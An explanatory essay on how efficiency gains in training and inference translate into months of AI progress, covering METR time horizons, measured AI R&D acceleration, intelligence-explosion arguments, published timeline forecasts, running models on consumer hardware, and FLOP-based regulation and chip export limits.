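Forecasters usually work with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by efficiency. Epoch AI explains it with a graph of capability against training computation. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a company can reach the same capability with less computation, or a higher capability with the same computation.

Suppose a capability needs an effective compute of E, today's best training run has E₀, and effective compute grows G-fold a year. The capability arrives after

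years = ln(E ÷ E₀) ÷ ln(G)

A new method that multiplies efficiency by m turns E₀ into m × E₀. The difference between the two dates is

years gained = ln(m) ÷ ln(G)

Because E cancels out, a forecaster can calculate how much sooner a method makes a capability available without knowing how much computation the capability requires.

G is the yearly growth of physical computation multiplied by the yearly growth of efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. It recommends four- to fivefold as a baseline for the future. If computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves by the familiar threefold, G is 12. If computation grows fivefold, G is about 8 with the 1.57-fold yearly efficiency gain that Patel and Han measured in small models, 15 with a threefold gain,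 and 50 with Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain.

| One-off gain in training efficiency | G = 8 | G = 12 | G = 15 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22-fold | 1.1 months | 1.0 months | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.7-fold | 3.1 months | 2.6 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 3-fold | 6.3 months | 5.3 months | 4.9 months | 3.4 months |

Estimates of G that differ sixfold change the answer by less than a factor of two, so it is more important to check the multiplier than the trend. For example, the looped model U-MoLT's 1.7-fold gain would be equivalent to 2.6 months of progress if it saved computation, but it saves training text instead.

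The best-supported gain from looping is 1.22-fold, or about one month, which is the top of *SMELT*'s range. For a small model, 4-bit training gives a net gain of roughly 6%, or nine days, and large models probably gain more. Ternary weights and diffusion don't reduce training computation in ordinary conditions. On present evidence, the four techniques together are therefore worth a couple of months at most for training.

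### The same gain as a time horizon

A forecaster can also ask how much more capable the best model will be on a given date. The most widely used scale for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models by giving skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people need for a task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

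Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, longer tasks. The conversion is

horizon multiplier = 2^(months gained ÷ 3.6)

A threefold training gain, equivalent to 5.3 months, would multiply the horizon by 2.8, from 27 hours to about 75. A 1.22-fold gain would raise it from 27 hours to about 33.

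These results are probably too high, because they combine numbers from different periods. The growth rates behind G are averages over many years, while the 3.6-month doubling time reflects the recent pace, to which reinforcement learning has contributed a lot. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over all its data and 131 days since 2023. With the 196-day figure, which matches the long-run growth rates better, a threefold gain multiplies the horizon by only 1.8. A gain in ordinary pretraining may also improve performance on long software tasks less than it improves loss.

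The doubling time is fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend a poor guide, but the problem matters less for models with horizons of many hours.

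A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace three days of an employee's work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

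### Gains that the trend already includes

The trend already includes gains from a steady supply of new methods, but the formula adds each new method's gain to the trend. This double counting is the most common error in this kind of forecast.

Suppose efficiency normally triples every year, and this year a new method contributes a factor of 1.5. If other new methods contribute a factor of 2, the total is 3, and the forecast should not change. If they contribute 2.7, the total is 4.05, or 1.35 times the usual gain, and the forecast should move by about 1.4 months. Putting 1.5 into the formula gives 2 months in both cases.

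The trend may already reflect some of these techniques. OpenAI reportedly used looping in GPT-6 Astra, and NVIDIA has trained several large models in 4-bit precision. A trend fitted to recent models includes whatever gains these methods produced, even if outsiders learned of them only later. A new paper on either technique is therefore weak evidence that progress is about to speed up.

A technique should move the forecast if it makes the year's total gain larger than usual, or if it removes a limit that would otherwise have slowed the trend. One such limit is the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the yearly increase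 in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. A 1.4-fold efficiency gain would then make up for one year of the shortfall. A forecast based on the old trend would stay on schedule, and only a forecast that had allowed for the slowdown would move earlier. Developers could also make up the shortfall by using more chips.

Scarce text is another possible limit, which the data savings from looping and diffusion could help to lift.

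A one-off efficiency gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a lasting increase in the rate of progress brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. If efficiency improved fourfold a year instead of threefold, with growth in computation unchanged, a milestone three years away would arrive almost four months early, and one six years away about seven and a half months early.

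It can take several models to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend. After Anthropic released its unusually capable Mythos Preview in spring 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that the jump might be temporary, because the company had probably moved to a larger class of model. Later internal models led METR to consider a lasting change more likely. Looping has no comparable series yet, only a handful of models with one design change each.

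### What developers do with cheaper inference

Quantization and diffusion mostly reduce the cost of running models, so their multipliers do not belong in the formula for training. A company that can run its model for a third of the cost has four main uses for the savings, and each has diminishing returns.

An efficiency gain can let the model reason for longer. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 generated about four times as many tokens with a chain of thought as without one, and its error rate on AIME 2026 fell from 20% to 12%. Even if quadrupling the tokens again cut the error rate by the same proportion, it would fall by only about 5 more percentage points. Harder tests leave more room for improvement, but each further gain still takes several times as many tokens.

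The company can also run more attempts during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the difference between good and bad answers. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% with 10 attempts, 88% with 20, and 98% with 40. More attempts therefore help most on problems the model rarely solves, and not at all on those it never solves. In METR's data on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

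In reinforcement learning, an inference saving does become a training saving, but only for part of the budget:

training multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ m)

Here s is the share of the training budget spent on generating answers, and m is the inference multiplier. If generation took 30% of the budget, making it three times as efficient (m = 3) would give a training multiplier of 1.25, a gain of about one month with G = 12. If generation took 70%, the multiplier would be 1.9 and the gain about three months. The technique has to work for the large batches used in this kind of training, which favours quantization over diffusion.

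A third use is to run more AI agents on research. Doubling the number of agents doesn't double progress, because they duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. If that relation held more widely, progress would grow roughly as research labour to the power 0.3, so three times as many researchers would make progress 1.4 times as fast. That would turn a threefold yearly gain in efficiency into a 4.6-fold gain, worth about two extra months for each year it lasted. This is optimistic because it assumes that AI agents already do all the research labour and that faster engineering is as useful as more researchers.

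Finally, the company can lower its prices. Customers tend to adopt AI first where it is worth most to them, so each further price cut makes less valuable uses worthwhile. Lower prices do not directly raise the best available capability, but they can increase revenue, which pays for more chips.

Spending figures suggest that customers use much more AI as it gets cheaper. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If prices for a given quality fell 1.7-fold in 2025, as in Zhu's index, 4.7 times the revenue would mean about 8 times as much use, adjusted for quality. Lower prices may not have caused this growth, because the models also became much more useful. Still, the growth in use means that a forecaster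 should expect most inference savings to go toward more AI work rather than leave chips idle.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Research is potentially the most important use of cheap inference because AI systems that do research find new efficiencies, which make the next AI researchers cheaper or better. Anthropic tests one part of this loop by asking each new model to speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and does not carry over to real training runs.

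The best evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

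The main public measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

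The cause is harder to establish than the speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not responsible. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress, and Zinner points out that computation spent on experiments and agents may also have grown. On the other hand, researchers described trying ideas that they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure is an informed guess, but by people who saw much more than anyone else outside the company.

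Code output is weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that, if the code is equally good, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even a correct estimate of researcher output would not measure progress, which also depends on experiments.

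When progress speeds up, a one-off gain is equivalent to fewer months of progress. If Anthropic's effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale would make it 144-fold. With physical computation still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to improve 36-fold a year, which is high but within Epoch AI's range of 2- to 50-fold. A threefold gain would then be equivalent to less than three months of progress instead of five. The acceleration would change a forecast far more than any of the four techniques.

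### Whether the feedback can keep growing

Faster progress today doesn't settle whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. The usual test is a parameter called r, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes as

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1.2, doubling the total research ever done makes AI 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 13% less time, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the workforce becomes only 1.6 times as large, the next doubling takes 23% longer, and progress slows.

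Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and depend on disputed rates of past progress. Epoch AI notes that some analyses assume efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold and the research inputs are the same, r is about twice as high, so an estimate of 0.7 becomes about 1.5. Uncertainty about past efficiency gains therefore makes it harder to predict whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence.

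One objection is that AI researchers will run short of chips for experiments. An agent can propose ideas with little compute, but testing them requires training models. Small tests are not always enough. Finding the best recipe for 4-bit training, for example, would have taken long runs regardless of the team's size.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's result rules out the most pessimistic version of this objection. If computation were already a hard limit, extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace of progress while computation grew at the same rate. But computation could still become a limit later, as labour becomes more plentiful relative to chips. Davidson always considered that version more plausible and has changed position on it only slightly. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but that assessment is hard to weigh because Anthropic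 redacted the details.

A second objection concerns gains that grow with scale, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. During an intelligence explosion, AI would improve much faster than companies can build chips, so this kind of gain would largely disappear. Estimates of r based on past progress would therefore be too high.

Davidson replies that the bias is probably small, because companies will likely compare their new methods with ones only a few months old. To see how the bias could be measured, suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain at constant computation is 2.5-fold.

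This is the right comparison, and it removes most of the problem with using the transformer's long history. But the remaining bias matters if r is close to 1. In Davidson's example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would lower r from 1.2 to 0.9 and change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. More frequent comparisons would reduce the bias, but they would not show whether researchers could have found the new methods without larger runs to test them on. Davidson calls on companies to publish the measurements, which would do more to settle the question than further argument about historical trends.

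Davidson expects full automation to speed up AI progress two- to threefold even if r is below 1, though without any further acceleration.

### What published forecasts assume

Forecasts rarely list individual techniques. Most either extend a trend that includes all sources of progress or ask people for a date.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 Forecasting Research Institute poll of experts, forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") and members of the public. The median expert gave even odds that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. For AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median years were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming such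 AI arrives this century.

The panel did not have to state an assumption about efficiency, but its answers imply one. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is a doubling time of nearly seven months, close to METR's long-run trend and about half the recent pace. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 by 2030 then requires a doubling time of more than two years. Medians from separate questions don't have to form a consistent path, but together these suggest that experts expected progress to slow sharply. At METR's current pace, which is similar for 50% and 80% success, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

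Recent experience counts against such forecasts of slow progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but that AI experts had also underestimated it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an explicit model based on effective compute. The group estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to automate a given kind of work, then calculates when developers will have it, including the speedup from AI research. At first, the group used METR's time horizons to estimate this requirement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of these horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon needed to automate coding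 from three years to one. These and other changes moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group later looked for other anchors because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They extrapolated the uplift minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, doubling that quantity once brings the factor to 2, and doubling it again brings the factor to 3.

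METR's assessment then changed the forecast considerably. In August, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply exactly that speedup. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their methods make different assumptions:

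| Method | Predicted date | Assumption about future progress |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 | Recent pace continues without further acceleration |
| Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 | Gains keep growing exponentially |
| Extending Anthropic's data on automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Recent trend in automation continues |
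| Full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 | More automation speeds up progress further |

These methods are not independent, because most use recent data from a few companies, and METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the group's conclusion. If the 80% figure is too high, or if the acceleration is limited to tasks with checkable answers, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Davidson finds the evidence for accelerating progress less convincing than the group does.

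The summary of the November update doesn't mention quantization, ternary weights, looping or diffusion. Efficiency enters the full model through effective compute, and the simpler methods include it in whichever trend they extend. A forecaster accounting for one of these techniques must estimate how much its gain exceeds the progress already assumed, then apply the formula. A 1.22-fold training gain would shift the forecast by at most about one month, while the dates in the table differ by more than a year.

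## Capable models on smaller hardware

Efficiency also affects how soon a capability that first appeared in a large data centre can run on a machine anyone can buy. Compression matters more for this than for advancing the frontier, because ordinary computers often have too little memory for a model they could otherwise run. Quantization and ternary weights do little to raise the capability of the best model a company can train, but they often determine whether a laptop or phone can run a given model.

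### The lag behind the frontier

The most careful measurement comes from Epoch AI, which compared the world's best models with the best open models that fit on one gaming GPU. Epoch AI first calculated how large a model each card can hold:

memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

The calculation assumes 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes each, 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token text, and 2 GiB for other software needs (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB). On these assumptions, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 holds about 27 billion weights, and the newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, holds about 40 billion. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to each group's top scores and measured the average time between the two lines.

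The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that.

These figures date from August 2025, and Epoch AI has not updated them. Newer evidence is less rigorous. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits in the 128 GB of Apple's top laptop and generates at least five tokens per second. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural unit, so a score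 of 40 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The scores also come from full-precision versions, and the article estimates that 4-bit copies usually score 1 to 3 points lower.

This rise did not require heavy compression. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that scored 47, fits on the laptop only when most of its weights are compressed to about 2 bits each. But Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 in an ordinary 4-bit file of 15 GB. Better training had enabled a small model to score nearly as high as one with ten times as many weights.

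Small models may already be good enough for everyday questions. Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, cites results from *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), in which the best local model matched or beat a frontier model on 23.2% of queries in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. But many everyday queries are easy, which leaves little room for a stronger model to do better.

### Open models that few people can run

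Headlines about open models being only months behind usually refer to models of any size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from the release of the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high as an open model to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Release-day figures therefore slightly understate the lag, which grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

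Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's task lengths. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Most people can't run the largest of these models at home. Tunguz notes that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion weights, so even a ternary version would take about 600 GB. Osman (2026) writes in *The Desktop Frontier* that GLM 5.2, which has 744 billion weights, needs an NVIDIA DGX Station or eight professional graphics cards. Osman predicts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 is a few months behind the frontier, models on that card would trail the frontier by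 more than a year and a half, much longer than the lag Epoch AI measured.

### From file size to device

The largest model a device can hold depends on the memory left after the KV cache and other needs:

billions of weights = 8 × GB left for weights ÷ bits per weight

A phone never gives an app all of its memory. PrismML reports that a 12 GB iPhone makes about 6 GB available. The other memory budgets below are assumptions. With an 8-bit cache, a model like Llama 3 8B needs about 1 GB for 16,000 tokens, 4 GB for 64,000 and 8 GB for 128,000. The table reserves 1 GB for the cache on the phone, 4 GB on the smaller laptop and 8 GB on the two largest devices, plus overhead of 0.5 GB on the phone and 2 GB elsewhere. Larger models often need more cache.

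| Device | Memory available | Left for weights | Largest model at 16 bits | At 4.5 bits (NVFP4) | At 1.71 bits (ternary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 12 GB | 6 GB | 4.5 GB | 2 billion | 8 billion | 21 billion |
| Laptop, 32 GB | 24 GB | 18 GB | 9 billion | 32 billion | 84 billion |
| Laptop, 128 GB | 110 GB | 100 GB | 50 billion | 178 billion | 468 billion |
| NVIDIA H100, 80 GB | 80 GB | 70 GB | 35 billion | 124 billion | 327 billion |

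A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on the H100 or the large laptop. At 4 bits it also fits on the smaller laptop, but barely if the file takes 18 GB, which is PrismML's figure for a good 4-bit build. The 5.9 GB ternary version fits easily on either laptop but would leave the phone almost no room for a cache, so PrismML's phone version is the 3.9 GB binary one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B takes 63 GB in its original 4-bit format and fits on a single H100.

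The ternary column is partly hypothetical. The strongest ternary models so far have about 27 billion weights, and a 235-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 points on easy tests when Intel's researchers converted it to ternary weights.

A model too large for a device's memory can still run from disk, but slowly. In *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, Ferreira (2026) describes software that runs a 1.5 TB model with 25 GB of memory. Suppose a model has 40 billion active weights at 4 bits, or 20 GB, and the computer reads them from a disk at 10 GB per second. Each token then takes two seconds, and a 20,000-token chain of thought takes about 11 hours. Few people would wait that long for an answer, though keeping frequently used experts in memory would shorten the wait.

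A forecaster can roughly convert a memory saving into months by comparing it with how fast the models needed for a given capability have been shrinking. In a separate post, Tunguz estimates that the number of weights needed to match GPT-4o on one programming test fell 450-fold in 23 months, from 1.8 trillion to 4 billion. Going from 4.5 bits per weight to 1.71 lets a device hold 2.6 times as many weights, which at that rate is worth

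23 × ln(2.6) ÷ ln(450) ≈ 3.6 months

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the starting point is a guess. If the model had a tenth as many weights as that guess, the saving would be equivalent to nearly six months. Both numbers are based on the assumption that ternary weights don't reduce quality, and a single short programming test probably exaggerates how fast models have been shrinking. The move from 16 to 4 bits should not count as a new gain, because Epoch AI's measurement is already based on 4-bit weights.

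### What does not shrink

Factual knowledge depends mainly on the total number of weights. Thinking Machines Lab reports that despite its strong reasoning, Inkling 2 Mini scores in line with other models of its size on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy. Compression can reduce knowledge further. In the Ouro team's experiments, models stored about 2 bits of information per weight, but a ternary weight can hold at most 1.585 bits. A model that has filled its capacity with facts must therefore lose some of them when its weights become ternary.

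Search and tools can make up for some of this missing knowledge. Besides its lead in web research, Inkling 2 Mini leads open models of similar size on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use. These comparisons do not show how much search narrows the gap to frontier models. Searching also requires a connection, may reveal private questions to another company, and fills the cache. In the example above, ten web pages of 5,000 tokens each would take up about 3.3 GB of the cache, more than half the memory an app can use on the phone.

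Models made to fit smaller hardware lose more performance on long agentic tasks than on short tests, as with Bonsai 2 and Syzygy Research's Majorana 1. The binary Bonsai that fits on a phone lost fewer than 4 points in mathematics but 14 in tool use. Better training can recover much of this loss, as Bonsai 2.5 showed.

Long texts also take up memory and time. Epoch AI notes that today's reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the cache in its calculation from 6.6 to 15 GiB. The largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would then shrink from about 40 billion weights to about 25 billion. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that generation on Apple's recent top laptops slows by 30% to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens. Long prompts are also a problem on phones, because smaller weights barely speed up reading them. For one iPhone demonstration, PrismML loaded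 image context it had already processed.

Battery life also limits phones. Suppose a phone has a 15 watt-hour battery, draws 5 watts while generating and produces 10 tokens per second. A full charge would last three hours and yield 108,000 tokens, fewer than the roughly 152,000 output tokens Inkling 2 Mini averages per task on the Intelligence Index. Phones also lack fans, so they may have to slow down to avoid overheating. But the energy limit is easing. Tunguz reports that useful output per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

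### Legal thresholds in training FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it gives the developers of such models extra duties. Compression can make a model available to millions more people without changing its training computation, so this measure does not capture it. The measure also excludes gains at inference from longer reasoning or more attempts at a problem.

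Better training methods also weaken the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 7 × 10²⁴ next year, which is below the threshold. Small models can also train on very large amounts of data without reaching it. By the standard formula, a dense model with 27 billion weights would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach it.

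A FLOP threshold still has advantages. Developers can estimate training computation before a run begins, but can test capabilities only afterwards. New capabilities also tend to appear first in the largest runs, so the threshold covers most of the models whose risks are least familiar. Under the Act, the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold as technology improves.

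This defence is weakened by the fact that a capability can remain dangerous after it stops being new. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents. Three months is a short period, though, and the polls would miss many attacks on companies.

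Training thresholds are therefore useful for identifying new frontier models, but regulators also need to test what models can do and track which hardware can run them. The lag before capable models run on smaller hardware gives regulators some time to prepare. A government cannot recall every copy of a model's weights once they are published, so any restriction on release must take effect before publication. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

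### Limits on chip exports

Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips face a similar problem, because efficiency lets a country do more with the chips it has. Quantization reduces the number of chips needed to hold and serve a model, and methods like 4-bit storage on the H100 make older chips more useful. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. This gap alone does not show how well the restrictions work, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

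The main counterargument is that the same savings also help those with the most hardware. Suppose one country has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, and both become three times as efficient. They can now do what used to take 300,000 and 30,000 chips, so the first country's lead is still tenfold. But a dangerous use that used to take 20,000 chips is now within the second country's reach. Efficiency gains therefore weaken export limits meant to keep a capability out of reach more than those meant to preserve a lead.

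The companies with the most AI hardware may also be extending their lead. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the long-term position of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If so, cheap inference could even help the leading companies, provided it raises their revenue.

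Training still needs large clusters. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its 16-bit rating, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip nearly 800 years, or 3,000 chips about three months. With a threefold efficiency gain, the run would still need 1,000 chips for the same three months. The four techniques therefore weaken limits on running models much more than limits on training them. Even a small model needs many chips if a company or government wants to run thousands of copies at once.
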